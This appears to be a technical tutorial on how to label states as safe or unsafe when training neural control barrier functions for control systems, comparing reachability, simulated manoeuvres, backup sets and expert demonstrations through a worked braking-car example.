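# Identifying Safe and Unsafe Sets in Continuous State Spaces for Training Safety Certificates

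## What a safety certificate is and why it needs labelled states

A safety certificate is a function that proves a control system, such as a car, drone, robot arm or satellite, will avoid failure. The function maps the system's current state to a number. If that number meets certain conditions as the system moves, a suitable controller can keep the system inside a known region forever. For a long time engineers derived certificates by hand, one system at a time. Over roughly the last decade, researchers have instead trained neural networks to represent them, which requires examples of states labelled safe and states labelled unsafe.

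Labelling states as safe or unsafe is difficult because a state can be unsafe before anything has gone wrong. A car heading for a wall ten metres away at motorway speed has not crashed yet, but it is about to, whatever the driver does. Whoever labels the states has to judge this correctly across a continuum, but can label only finitely many of them.

### States, controls and failure

The state x is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as a car's position and speed. The control input u is whatever the controller gets to choose, within the limits of the actuators; the controls inside those limits are the admissible ones, and U stands for the set of them. Most work on certificates assumes control-affine dynamics:

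x' = f(x) + g(x)u

Here x' is the rate of change of the state, f(x) is the drift when the control u is zero, and g(x) describes how the control affects that rate. Because the control enters linearly, the safety condition becomes a linear constraint on u.

The failure set contains the states that the system must never enter. Designers usually define it geometrically, for example as the states where the signed distance to an obstacle is negative or the drone is below the ground. A set of states is controlled forward invariant if, from any state in it, some admissible control can keep the system in the set forever. To avoid failure forever, the system must stay inside a controlled forward invariant set that does not overlap the failure set.

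*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) defines the backward reachable set as all states from which no control policy can prevent eventual failure, including the failure set itself. The complement of the backward reachable set is the largest controlled forward invariant set that avoids failure, also known as the viability kernel. Finding the boundary between these two sets takes a lot of computation, and *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So, Serlin and colleagues, 2023) puts the practical limit of the standard grid-based solvers at about five state dimensions.

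Some papers use "safe set" for everything outside the failure set, while others use it for the region that the certificate protects. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) use separate symbols for the geometric specification and the set that the learned function certifies. They warn that a function based on geometric intuition may well fail the condition on its derivative. The braking car below is the simplest example of such a failure.

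### Control barrier functions

The underlying idea comes from a 1942 paper by the mathematician Mitio Nagumo, which Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated from German in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. It concerns a system with no control input and a region where some smooth function h is non-negative. Provided the gradient of h does not vanish on the boundary, the system can never leave the region if and only if h is not decreasing at any boundary point. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the later history. Other mathematicians rediscovered the result around 1970, and researchers did so again in the 2000s under the name "barrier certificate", as a way to verify systems that mix continuous motion with discrete jumps. Viability theory extended invariance to systems with inputs, and combining these lines of work produced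 the control barrier function.

A control barrier function (CBF) is a continuously differentiable function h of the state. The states where h(x) ≥ 0 form the certified set. For h to count as a CBF, every state in a domain that contains the certified set must have some admissible control u with

∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

where α is a continuous, strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The left side is h', the rate at which h changes as the system moves. This inequality is the derivative condition. Most implementations take α(h) = γh for a positive constant γ.

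On the boundary of the certified set, h is zero, so the right side of the condition is also zero and h cannot decrease. Inside the set, h may decrease, but the maximum rate gets smaller as h approaches zero. With the linear choice of α, the bound is h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−γt), so if h starts positive, it can approach zero but never cross it. If the condition also holds outside the set, h must increase there, and the system drifts back in after a disturbance pushes it out.

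Ames and colleagues state as a theorem that any Lipschitz continuous controller (one whose output changes at a bounded rate with the state) that always picks a control satisfying the condition keeps the certified set invariant, provided the gradient of h does not vanish on the boundary. Conversely, if some controller keeps a closed and bounded set of this form invariant, then h is a CBF on that set, so in principle the condition does not exclude any such set that a controller could keep invariant.

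The theorem guarantees that the system stays inside the certified set, but not that this set excludes every failure state. That must be ensured separately. If the certified set does exclude them, it lies inside the viability kernel, since the kernel is the largest failure-free set in which the system can be kept.

A CBF also yields a controller. Suppose some other controller, perhaps a human driver or a neural network, proposes an action u_nom. The safety filter solves a small optimisation problem at each instant:

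minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² over u in U, subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The objective is quadratic and the constraint is linear in u, so this is a quadratic program that takes little compute to solve. If the proposed action already satisfies the constraint, the filter passes it through unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes the nearest action that does. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, mention quadratic-program controllers of this general type running at 200 to 1,000 times a second on a walking robot and on scale-model cars.

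### A car in front of a wall

A car at distance d from a wall approaches it at speed v ≥ 0. The control u is the braking deceleration, which ranges from 0 to a maximum of a. The dynamics are d' = −v and v' = −u. The failure set is d < 0.

Under full braking, the car needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 20 m/s with a maximum deceleration of 5 m/s², it needs 400/10 = 40 m. A car travelling at 20 m/s only 30 m from the wall has not failed yet, but it can no longer avoid a collision, because even under full braking it reaches the wall at 10 m/s. In general, if d is the distance to the wall, every state with v² > 2ad belongs to the backward reachable set, and the states with v² ≤ 2ad make up the viability kernel.

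The function h = d is non-negative exactly when the car has not hit the wall, but it fails as a certificate because its rate of change, −v, does not depend on the control. The derivative condition becomes v ≤ α(d). Since α(0) = 0, any car still moving at the wall violates it, whatever α the designer picked and however hard the car brakes. In the terminology of *BarrierNet* (Xiao, Hasani and colleagues, 2021), h = d has relative degree two, meaning that one must differentiate it twice before the control appears. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) likewise notes that when this kind of system is at the limit with positive speed, a bounded input cannot overcome inertia.

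The failure also occurs in simulation. *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026) takes a position-based barrier designed to keep an object that sets its velocity directly from hitting a wall, and applies it to an object that can only set its acceleration. The second object hit the wall when it started at 2 m and at 5 m. The safety guarantee no longer holds when the object's initial approach is too fast, even if its starting position counts as safe.

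One standard fix is to limit the speed in proportion to the distance, requiring v ≤ γd. This works if the brakes are unlimited. For the equivalent textbook system with limited brakes, So and colleagues show that the only valid setting is γ = 0, which forbids any approach. For the car, γ = 1 per second would allow a speed of 20 m/s at a distance of 20 m, which is half the distance the car needs to stop.

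What does work is to subtract the stopping distance:

h = d − v²/(2a)

The rate of change of h is d' − v·v'/a = −v + uv/a = −v(1 − u/a), which is zero under full braking, u = a. The certified set is where h ≥ 0, so −α(h) ≤ 0 there and a rate of zero satisfies the condition. This set, v² ≤ 2ad, is the whole viability kernel, so no valid certificate for this car can cover more.

The value of h is the distance that would remain between the car and the wall after the car stopped under full braking, so it stays constant while the brakes are fully on. Outside the certified set, the condition fails for any moving car because h would have to rise, and the brakes can at best hold it steady. No control input can bring the car back into the set, so the theorem's additional guarantee, that the state drifts back after a disturbance, is not available here. A designer who wants some margin can use a lower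 braking deceleration in the formula than the car can achieve. Using 4 m/s² gives another valid CBF with a smaller certified set, which starts 50 m from the wall at a speed of 20 m/s.

The filter for this car reduces to the inequality u ≥ a(1 − γh/v). With γ = 0.5 per second and a driver holding 20 m/s, the filter does nothing at 100 m from the wall, where h is 60, and begins to act at 80 m. A car still travelling at 20 m/s must brake at 2.5 m/s² at 60 m and at the full 5 m/s² at 40 m. At 30 m it would need 6.25 m/s², which is more than the brakes can provide, so the quadratic program has no solution. Early control versions of barrier certificates required h' ≥ 0 at every state, not just at the boundary, so the car would have to brake fully from a kilometre away. The term −α(h) avoids this.

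Formulas of this shape turn up in real designs. For lane keeping, Ames and colleagues subtract the squared sideways speed, divided by twice the maximum sideways acceleration, from the 0.9 m of room a car has in its lane. Their cruise-control example is a good warning. They begin with a barrier that keeps a 1.8-second gap to the vehicle ahead, valid if the wheels can exert any force whatever. In simulation the resulting controller went past typical comfort limits on acceleration, and they had to derive a second barrier that respects a bound on the force. (Against a stationary wall, 1.8 seconds at 20 m/s is 36 m, four metres short for the car above.)

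### The training loss and its labels

For the car, two state variables and a page of algebra are enough. Most systems allow nothing so neat. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, survey the alternative: let a neural network represent h, draw a large finite sample of states, and penalise the network wherever it violates one of the conditions. The usual loss has three parts. In the form that Yang and Sibai use, with weights w and small positive margins m, it is the sum of

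- the safe term, w₁ · Σ max(0, m₁ − h(x)), over states with a safe label;
- the unsafe term, w₂ · Σ max(0, m₂ + h(x)), over states with an unsafe label;
- the derivative term, w₃ · Σ max(0, m₃ − ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) − α(h(x))), over pairs of a state and a control.

Each term in the sum is a hinge loss. It is zero when the network satisfies the condition by at least the margin, and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall. Some papers, including those by So and Dawson and their co-authors, use an equivalent formulation that flips the sign of h, so that negative values are safe.

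The unsafe term pushes h below zero, and it has to cover the failure set. It does not have to cover the rest of the backward reachable set, because if the derivative condition holds throughout the certified set and that set avoids failure, the set cannot contain a state from which failure is unavoidable. So unsafe labels taken directly from geometry are always correct, although they miss some states from which failure is unavoidable.

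Safe labels have no such margin for error, because the safe term pulls every state it covers into the certified set, and a valid certificate cannot include a state outside the viability kernel. The safe term is still necessary, as So and colleagues explain. Suppose some control can always drive a function quickly upwards to a maximum of zero at a goal state. Shifting the function down slightly makes it negative everywhere, so the certified set is empty. Yet on any finite sample that misses the goal itself, a small enough shift leaves both the unsafe term and the derivative term at zero, so without the safe term the network would incur no loss.

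In principle, the derivative term requires only the dynamics and a control, not labels. Dawson and colleagues solve the filter's quadratic program with slack at each sampled state and penalise the slack. Yang and Sibai instead use the recorded control, and compute the term only where the state and its successor are both labelled safe. This is convenient with recorded trajectories, but a wrong safe label then enters the loss twice.

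Not every state needs a label. Leaving a gap between the safe and unsafe groups gives a continuous h room to fall from m₁ to −m₂. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, Tabbara and Sibai (2025) train on a robot that must avoid a circular obstacle of radius r. They count states within r of the centre as unsafe and states at r + 3 or more as safe, and leave the states in between out of training. *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020) samples only the unsafe region, the set of possible starting states, and the domain as a whole. A state that is neither a starting state nor unsafe gets no label, and the derivative condition applies to it only if it falls in a narrow belt around h = 0.

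An unlabelled gap matters less if something else constrains the states in it. Suppose that for the car at 20 m/s, someone labels every state beyond 60 m safe and every state with d < 0 unsafe. If the derivative condition holds throughout the gap, with the true braking limit, the edge of the certified set must lie between 40 m and 60 m. If the derivative term covers only pairs with safe labels, nothing in the loss constrains the states in the gap, and the position of the edge depends on how the network interpolates.

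The weights in the loss also matter. *Learning a Better Control Barrier Function Under Uncertain Dynamics* (2023) usually gives a weight above one to the error of mistaking unsafe states for safe ones, on the grounds that this is far more disastrous than the reverse. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) trains in two phases, first separating safe from unsafe samples and then adding the derivative condition, with an extra penalty on the unsafe samples that have the highest values of h. Training this way does not prove that a certificate is valid. Dawson and colleagues stress that zero loss on the sample is only statistical evidence, and *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) notes that the sample penalties used to train its own network do not necessarily produce a valid certificate.

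So and colleagues found that earlier papers get their safe labels in different ways. Some use the set of starting states, some run an existing controller for a fixed number of steps and see what happens, and some assume that a safe set is available without explaining how to find it. An exact reachability computation would give the largest correct set, but it would also give a CBF directly, so there would be nothing left to train.

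### Two ways for a label to be wrong

A geometric label records only whether a state is in the failure set now, while a viability label records whether the system can still avoid failure from that state. The two labels agree for some systems. The robot in Tabbara and Sibai's obstacle example sets its velocity directly and can stop on the spot, so it can stay outside the obstacle from any state outside it. Inertia, or more generally any limit on how fast the control can change the relevant quantity, makes the labels differ.

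A false-safe label is a "safe" label on a state in the backward reachable set. Labelling by geometry gives one to the car at 30 m and 20 m/s. If we draw states uniformly with distances from 0 to 100 m and speeds from 0 to 30 m/s, none of them is in the failure set, so labelling by geometry marks them all safe. But the backward reachable set, where d < v²/10, fills 30% of that rectangle. When the network is trained on these labels, the safe term pushes it towards behaving like h = d, while the derivative term penalises it for doing so.

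A false-unsafe label is an "unsafe" label on a state from which failure can still be avoided. Geometric labels never produce one, because every state in the failure set is a failure by definition. False-unsafe labels come from caution, such as a rule of thumb with a generous margin or an underestimate of how hard the car can brake. For example, someone who assumes the car can brake at 4 m/s² when it can brake at 5 m/s² will label it unsafe at 45 m and 20 m/s, although it could stop with 5 m to spare.

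## Labelling a state by whether failure can still be avoided

When the dynamics and the failure set are known, a computer can in principle find the viability label of any state by working out the best that any controller could do from there and checking whether the system still fails. The exact calculation is feasible only for small systems. Larger ones need approximations, all of which get some labels wrong. Because false-safe labels are more harmful than false-unsafe ones, the kind of error an approximation makes matters more than the number of errors.

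### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

The exact method starts from a signed margin ℓ(x), which is negative in the failure set and non-negative outside it. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, note that the signed distance to the failure set always works. The value of a state is then the best achievable worst margin:

V(x) = max over controls of ( min over all t ≥ 0 of ℓ(x(t)) )

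Each way of controlling the system from x onwards has a smallest margin over time, and V(x) is the largest of these smallest margins. If V(x) is negative, every control leads to failure and x is in the backward reachable set. Otherwise x is in the viability kernel. For the car in front of the wall, the margin is the distance d and the best control is full braking. The distance is smallest when the car stops, so V = d − v²/(2a), the same function as in the stopping-distance argument.

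To compute V, a solver works backwards in time, in steps of length Δt:

V₀(x) = ℓ(x)

Vₖ₊₁(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u in U of Vₖ(x⁺) }

Here x⁺ is the state the system reaches from x after Δt under the control u. Vₖ is the smallest margin over the next k steps when the controls are chosen to make that margin as large as possible. It can only decrease as k grows, because a longer horizon leaves more time to fail. Once it stops decreasing, it equals V, apart from the error due to the time step.

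Suppose the car is 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s, with a maximum deceleration of 5 m/s² and steps of one second. V₀ is 30. After one second of full braking, the car is 12.5 m from the wall, so V₁ = 12.5. The next values are V₂ = 0, V₃ = −7.5 and V₄ = −10. The sequence stops there because the car is at rest, 10 m inside the wall in the model. A solver that stopped after two steps would have labelled this state safe.

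Without the minimum with ℓ(x) in the recursion, Vₖ would measure the margin only at the end of the horizon, so a car that could drive through a thin barrier and out the other side would count as safe. Bansal and colleagues use "backward reachable set" for the states that can end up in the target at exactly the final time, and "backward reachable tube" for those that can enter it at any point before then. In their terms, the states from which failure is unavoidable form a tube with an unlimited horizon.

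In continuous time, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation, which gives the method its name. With an unlimited horizon it reads

min{ ℓ(x) − V(x), max over u in U of ∇V(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) } = 0

Both terms must be non-negative. The first therefore keeps V from exceeding the current margin, and the second ensures that some admissible control keeps V from falling. That control satisfies the derivative condition wherever V ≥ 0, for any choice of α, so V is itself a control barrier function, at least where it is differentiable.

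The method also handles disturbances such as wind. It takes the minimum over the possible disturbances before maximising over u, so a state is safe only if the controller can avoid failure against the worst disturbance. Bansal and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that must stay five miles apart, where one is controlled and the other's manoeuvres are the disturbance.

The method is unusable for most robots because a standard solver stores V at every point of a grid over the state space. With 100 points along each axis, the grid has 10,000 points for the car, a million for a system with three state variables and 10¹² for one with six. At four bytes a point, storing V for the six-variable system takes four terabytes. In a comparison in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, the grid solver took 37.3 seconds on a three-variable lane-keeping problem, and a quadrotor model with 16 variables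 was far too large for it.

*Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a real-time solver for graphics processors, but at 100 grid points per axis, a hundredfold speed-up allows only about one more state variable. Exploiting the structure of the dynamics helps more. Bansal and colleagues report exact results for a ten-variable quadrotor model, obtained by splitting the dynamics into smaller subsystems that share some variables. Other researchers replace the grid with a neural network, and the same recursion can also run on a state that a network has learned from camera images, but the network's errors then carry over to the labels.

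### Simulating a library of emergency manoeuvres

A method that needs less computation simulates each manoeuvre μ in a finite library M of emergency manoeuvres, such as "brake hard and steer left", from the state x for T seconds. It records the smallest margin c_μ(x) along each trajectory and labels the state safe if the largest of these margins is non-negative. This takes one short simulation per manoeuvre per state, and the computation doesn't grow exponentially with the state dimension.

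Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, label states this way for a simulated small-scale race car with six state variables. Rather than a yes or no, their label is a number between −1 and 1,

y = tanh( (1/κ) · max over μ in M of c_μ(x) )

where κ sets the scale, and they fit the barrier network to it by regression. The simulation includes the limits on how fast the steering can turn and the lag of the motor. It runs through a learned model of the car, so the labels are only as good as that model.

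Their library has 22 manoeuvres: three brake levels combined with six steering policies, plus four swerves at full throttle. To compare the geometric and viability labels, they sampled 12,000 states around an obstacle, varying heading, speed, sideslip and yaw rate, and simulated each manoeuvre for 1.5 seconds. The geometric label marks 8.57% of these states as unsafe, and the viability label marks 10.95%. Of the states that are safe by geometry, 2.60% are ones where no manoeuvre in the library avoids failure, though one outside it might.

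Geometric labels are least accurate at high speed, where a collision does the most damage. The correction affects 0.34% of the geometrically safe states below 1 m/s, where the car can stop almost on the spot, and 4.37% above 4 m/s. At 5 m/s, the learned unsafe region extends about 1.5 m beyond the obstacle on the side from which the car approaches. This distance is plausible because, with a friction coefficient of 1, as in the paper's racing simulations, stopping from 5 m/s takes at least 1.3 m even without any lag.

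The same study varied the manoeuvre library and the horizon separately. With a single manoeuvre, 6.53% of the geometrically safe states were labelled unsafe. This share fell steadily as the library grew, to 2.61% with eighteen manoeuvres, and then levelled off. Some other manoeuvre could therefore avoid failure from about 60% of the states labelled unsafe with only one. Lengthening the horizon raised the share only slightly, from 2.52% at 0.3 seconds to 2.60% from 0.5 seconds onwards.

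Vamsi and colleagues say the second plateau appears because every manoeuvre has brought the car to rest by 0.5 seconds. That can't be true of the four full-throttle swerves, and at 5 m/s even the hardest possible braking takes about that long. More likely, half a second is enough for the car to stop, hit the obstacle or get past it. If so, the plateau depends on there being only one obstacle. A car that swerved past it at full throttle could hit a second obstacle just behind it, and then a longer horizon would change the labels.

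The application to racing has a related gap because it trains one barrier for obstacles and another for the track's walls. Suppose swerving left is the only way to miss an obstacle, and swerving right is the only way to miss the wall. The state is then labelled "safe" for each barrier, although no single manoeuvre avoids both the obstacle and the wall. Measuring the clearance to obstacles and walls together in each simulation would close this gap, but it would tie the labels to one track layout.

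### A small library and a short horizon err in opposite directions

The library label approximates the exact value V by taking the maximum over a few manoeuvres instead of all controls, and the minimum over T seconds instead of all time.

A small library of manoeuvres can only lower the result, because the maximum covers fewer options. If the horizon were unlimited, the only possible errors would be false-unsafe labels, since a manoeuvre that stays safe forever proves that the state is viable. If the library instead contained every possible control but the horizon were short, the only possible errors would be false-safe labels, because taking the minimum over less time can only raise the result.

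When both approximations are used, a state can be wrongly labelled safe or wrongly labelled unsafe. Vamsi and colleagues call their labelled safe set an inner approximation of the viability kernel, meaning a set that lies entirely inside it. This would be true if the library were the only approximation, but a horizon that is too short can add states outside the kernel. A larger library makes the labelled safe set grow, and if the horizon is too short, that set can grow past the edge of the kernel.

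The braking car shows how large the horizon error can be. In 1.5 seconds of full braking from 20 m/s, the car covers 20 × 1.5 − ½ × 5 × 1.5² ≈ 24.4 m. A car that starts 30 m from the wall is still 5.6 m short of it when the simulation ends, so it gets a safe label. But it is still doing 12.5 m/s and needs another 15.6 m to stop. At this speed, every starting distance between 24.4 m and 40 m gets a false-safe label. In general, the width of the false-safe band is the distance the car still needs when the clock runs out:

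(v − aT)²/(2a), for v > aT

The band disappears only when T is at least v/a, the stopping time, which is four seconds at 20 m/s and six at 30 m/s. A horizon that works on one system may not work on another. The race car can stop from 5 m/s in about half a second, so 1.5 seconds is generous for it but far too short for a car on a motorway.

Suppose that the library contains only gentle braking at 3 m/s², still with a horizon of 1.5 seconds. At 5 m/s, the simulated car covers 4.1 m within the horizon, although it could stop in 2.5 m, so distances between 2.5 m and 4.1 m get false-unsafe labels. At 20 m/s, it covers 26.6 m within the horizon but needs 40 m to stop, so distances between 26.6 m and 40 m get false-safe labels. Comparing the total share of unsafe labels with the true share could hide these errors, because they partly cancel.

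A third approximation is easy to miss because it happens inside the simulator. A program checks the margin only at discrete times, so the system might fail briefly between two checks. *SafeSpace* (2026) notes that checking only at sampled times relaxes the true safe set, so the errors are false-safe. This is easy to correct if one knows how fast the margin can change. A car moving at 20 m/s, checked every 0.1 seconds, is never more than 1 m from a checked position, so requiring at least 1 m of clearance at every check covers the gaps.

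### The value function of one policy

Instead of a library, one can fix a single controller, or policy, π, and ask what happens if it runs forever. So and colleagues use the policy value function, which in the sign convention used for h is

V^π(x) = min over all t ≥ 0 of ℓ(x(t)), with π in control

This is the exact value function without the maximum over controls. They prove that V^π is a control barrier function for any policy π and any α. This holds because the minimum covers less and less of the trajectory as time passes under π. V^π therefore can't fall, and π itself always supplies a control that meets the derivative condition. V^π also never exceeds the current margin, so its certified set excludes the failure set.

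If V^π is exact, its non-negative region contains no false-safe states, because π avoids failure from every state in the region. The region may still leave out many viable states. For the car, a policy that always brakes at 4 m/s² gives V^π = d − v²/8, the cautious barrier from the earlier braking example. With a policy that never brakes, the region would contain only states in which the car is already stationary.

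"Forever" is still a problem for a simulator, and So and colleagues handle it with a recursion. If x(T) is the state after T seconds under π, then

V^π(x) = min{ smallest ℓ over the first T seconds, V^π(x(T)) }

They simulate π from many states and store each run's starting state, worst margin and final state. They then train the network towards the right-hand side, using its own current estimate in place of V^π(x(T)). A short simulation can therefore provide information about what happens long after it ends, because the estimate at the final state reflects other runs that started near there.

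However, a network that outputs the same very negative number everywhere also satisfies the recursion, and it labels every state unsafe. To exclude this solution, So and colleagues discount the future at a rate λ, which they start small and reduce to zero during training. At λ = 0 the target is V^π, and as λ grows without limit the target becomes ℓ, the geometric margin. Discounting therefore acts as a soft horizon, and it errs in the same direction as a hard one. For the car at 30 m and 20 m/s under full braking, their discounted formula gives −5.2 at λ = 0.1 per second, which correctly labels the state unsafe. At λ = 0.5 per second it gives +7.3, a false-safe label. They point out that the discounted solution no longer satisfies the derivative condition, which is a good reason to check that λ reached zero by the end of training.

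Because the safety filter built from V^π keeps at least as many states safe as π did, So and colleagues treat the filtered controller as a new policy, learn its value function, and repeat. This can enlarge the safe set when the first policy's is small. On a point mass with limited acceleration, the safe set covered nearly all of the true viability kernel after two rounds. They also tested a pair of quadcopters, with 12 state variables between them, that had to stay in radio range and avoid a moving obstacle. The initial policy ignored both requirements, but after two rounds the share of unsafe starting states was close to zero, 90% below the next best method's. On an F-16 model with 16 state variables, they recovered a much larger safe region than the other methods did.

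These results come from simulation. The theorem applies only to the exact V^π, so a network that approximates V^π still needs its own check of the derivative condition.

### Safe trajectories from model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) solves an optimisation problem for the best sequence of controls over the next T seconds, subject to the dynamics and the safety constraints. It applies the first part of the sequence, then solves the problem again. Because it searches a continuum of controls, it can find escape manoeuvres that no short library contains.

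Dai, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2022), in *Learning a Better Control Barrier Function*, collect labelled data by simulating ahead. They begin with a handcrafted barrier that is valid but too cautious, and train a network to learn the correction that would enlarge its certified set. While the real system runs under a filter based on the current barrier estimate, the program periodically simulates its future states. If the simulation reaches an unsafe state, the program records it as an unsafe example and hands control to model predictive control, which steers the real system away. The states that the real system visits become the safe examples. The training set therefore includes unsafe states without the real system having to enter them.

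The approach is slow, since the time to solve each problem grows with the horizon, but for labelling that matters less than it would for control. More worrying is that the optimisation problem, as Dai and colleagues state it, only requires the constraints to hold for the next T seconds. With T = 1.5, the car at 30 m and 20 m/s has a perfectly good solution. Half a second later it has none. The states along a recorded trajectory are safer bets than that, because the rest of the recording shows what happened next, but this evidence runs out towards the end of each recording. If the car is still moving in the last frame, nothing shows that the last few states were viable. (A solver for a nonlinear system can also miss a solution that exists, which gives a false-unsafe label.)

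### Ending the simulation in a known invariant set

All the horizon errors above occur because the simulation stops while the system could still be heading for failure. A longer horizon makes this less likely, and a condition on the state where the simulation ends rules it out.

Gurriet, Mote and colleagues (2020), in *A Scalable Safety Critical Control Framework for Nonlinear Systems*, build on this idea. It needs two ingredients. One is a backup set, a small set of states outside the failure set that a known controller can hold the system in forever. The other is a backup controller that drives the system towards that set. A state gets a safe label if, under the backup controller,

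- the system stays out of the failure set for the whole of the next T seconds, and
- at time T it is in the backup set.

For any horizon T, the states that pass form a controlled forward invariant set. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* proves this by having the system follow the backup controller from a passing state until it enters the backup set, then switch to the controller that keeps it there. The system never fails, so the state is viable. The tutorial also shows that a longer horizon can only add states. With this test, a horizon that is too short produces false-unsafe labels instead of false-safe ones.

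For the car, the natural backup set is every state in which it is stopped and not inside the wall. The car that starts 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s is still moving at 12.5 m/s after 1.5 seconds of full braking, so it fails the second condition and isn't labelled safe. A car that starts 100 m away at the same speed isn't labelled safe either, even though it has room to stop, because it can't stop within 1.5 seconds. With T = 4 seconds, every label at 20 m/s is correct.

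The table shows the results of applying several rules to states drawn uniformly, with distances from 0 to 100 m and speeds from 0 to 30 m/s. Percentages are of all states drawn, and braking is at 5 m/s² unless stated otherwise.

| A state is "safe" if the car | False-safe | False-unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| is not in the wall now | 30% | 0% |
| stays clear for 1.5 s of full braking | 12.7% | 0% |
| stays clear and is at rest after 1.5 s | 0% | 45.5% |
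| stays clear and is at rest after 4 s | 0% | 12.2% |
| stays clear and is at rest after 6 s | 0% | 0% |
| stays clear forever, braking at 4 m/s² | 0% | 7.1% |

The 45.5% is harmful mainly when states that fail the test are labelled unsafe. Passing the test proves that a state is viable, but a state that fails may also be viable, since another manoeuvre or a longer simulation might have succeeded. It is better to label the states that pass as safe, label the failure set as unsafe, and leave the rest unlabelled. Both kinds of label are then correct if the model is, and the derivative condition can determine where the boundary lies among the unlabelled states, provided that the training loss enforces the condition there.

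This scheme can use a library of manoeuvres. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) shows that one controller can bring the system to the backup set and a different one can hold it there, so swerving and braking can share one backup set. A state is viable if any manoeuvre in the library reaches that set safely, so adding manoeuvres can only change labels from falsely unsafe to correctly safe. For the race car, each full-throttle swerve would be followed by a stop, and the manoeuvre would count only if the car ended at rest and clear of everything.

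*Backup Control Barrier Functions* tested how much of the viability kernel one backup controller recovers by comparing it with the grid solution on two problems small enough to solve exactly. In lane keeping, a moderate steering controller that held a target speed gave a noticeably smaller set than the grid did, while a more aggressive one that also slowed the car to a stop gave an almost identical set. In an encounter between two aircraft, turning away as hard as possible matched the grid almost exactly, but that test assumed that the other aircraft held its course. The tutorial notes that the method handles a hostile disturbance badly, and the grid method has a real advantage there.

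Labelling takes little time even for large systems. Simulating the backup controller once for the 16-variable quadrotor took 4.92 milliseconds, so a million labels would take under an hour and a half on one machine.

The harder part is finding the backup set, which So and colleagues object can be difficult to compute. Without one, they argue, the designer must again choose a horizon and hope that it is long enough. The difficulty depends on the system. A ground vehicle among fixed obstacles can simply stop. For systems with a steady state that feedback can stabilise, *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) describes a common method of linearising the dynamics around that state, finding a quadratic Lyapunov function (an energy-like quantity that decreases under the controller), and using the region where the function is below some level as the backup set.

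An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its backup set has to describe some kind of flight that it can sustain. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports using backup manoeuvres in this way on an F-16 test aircraft. *Braking within Barriers* (Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar, 2025) considers a car with more grip on one side than the other, which can spin when the driver brakes hard. Its backup set therefore has to describe motion from which the car won't spin, rather than a car at rest.

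If someone has already verified a large invariant set, the simulation needs only one step. Lavanakul, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Filters for Black-Box Dynamical Systems by Learning Discriminating Hyperplanes*, sample states inside such a set and try several controls from each. They label the controls rather than the states, and a control is safe if the system is still in the set one step later. A network then learns the boundary between safe and unsafe controls from these labels. The method doesn't require equations for the dynamics, only the ability to run the system or a simulator of it. But it does require the invariant set, which most people who need labels don't have.

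## Labelling from safe demonstrations alone

The labelling methods so far simulate a known system and check whether it reaches a known failure set. Often, though, the only data are recordings of people or controllers doing a task well. Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* that almost every car manufacturer records its test drives. Such recordings contain many safe states but no failures. The training loss still needs unsafe labels, because a function equal to 1 everywhere satisfies both the safe term and the derivative term. The methods below create these labels by treating states the experts did not visit as unsafe.

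The safe labels also need care, because a recording may stop just before an unavoidable crash. Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, therefore require that the system be able to avoid failure from every recorded state. For a simulated car with inertia, they collected the driving data by hand to ensure this. Beyond that requirement, the demonstrator decides what counts as safe.

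### Balls around the data and a shell around the balls

Robey and colleagues assume known dynamics and a set of pairs, each consisting of a demonstrated state and the control that the expert applied there. Their construction has six steps:

1. Put a ball of radius ε around each demonstrated state. The union of these balls, without its outer boundary, is the region D.
2. Check that D lies inside the geometric safe set, meaning everything outside the failure set. If a ball sticks out, reduce ε or drop that state.
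3. Surround D with a shell N, which contains every state outside D that is within a distance σ of D's boundary.
4. Spread sample points throughout N, on a grid or at random, and label them unsafe. These points need no recorded control, so a computer can generate them.
5. Label the demonstrated states safe, except those too close to the shell.
6. Require the derivative condition at every demonstrated state, using the expert's own control.

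The exception in step 5 gives h enough distance to fall from m₁ at safe points to −m₂ at unsafe ones. If h has Lipschitz constant L, meaning it changes by at most L per unit of distance, safe and unsafe points must be at least (m₁ + m₂)/L apart. Demonstrated states closer than that to the shell lose their safe label, but the derivative condition still applies to them.

If training succeeds, h is negative throughout the shell, so every state in D or N with h ≥ 0 lies in D. The system's state moves continuously, so it cannot leave D without crossing the shell, and if it starts in the certified set, the derivative condition keeps it from reaching the shell. Robey and colleagues prove that finitely many samples are enough for this, if they are dense relative to how fast h can change. No states beyond the shell are labelled, so h may be positive there without guaranteeing safety. They therefore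 define the certified set only within D and N.

D can overlap the failure set even though the shell keeps the system inside D. For example, a driver who parks half a metre from a wall demonstrates a safe state, but a ball of radius 1 m around that state extends half a metre into the wall. The shell starts where the ball ends, so the part of the wall inside the ball gets no unsafe label, and the certified set could include it. Step 2 prevents this, but the method then needs more than demonstrations, because someone must know the failure set well enough to check that D avoids it.

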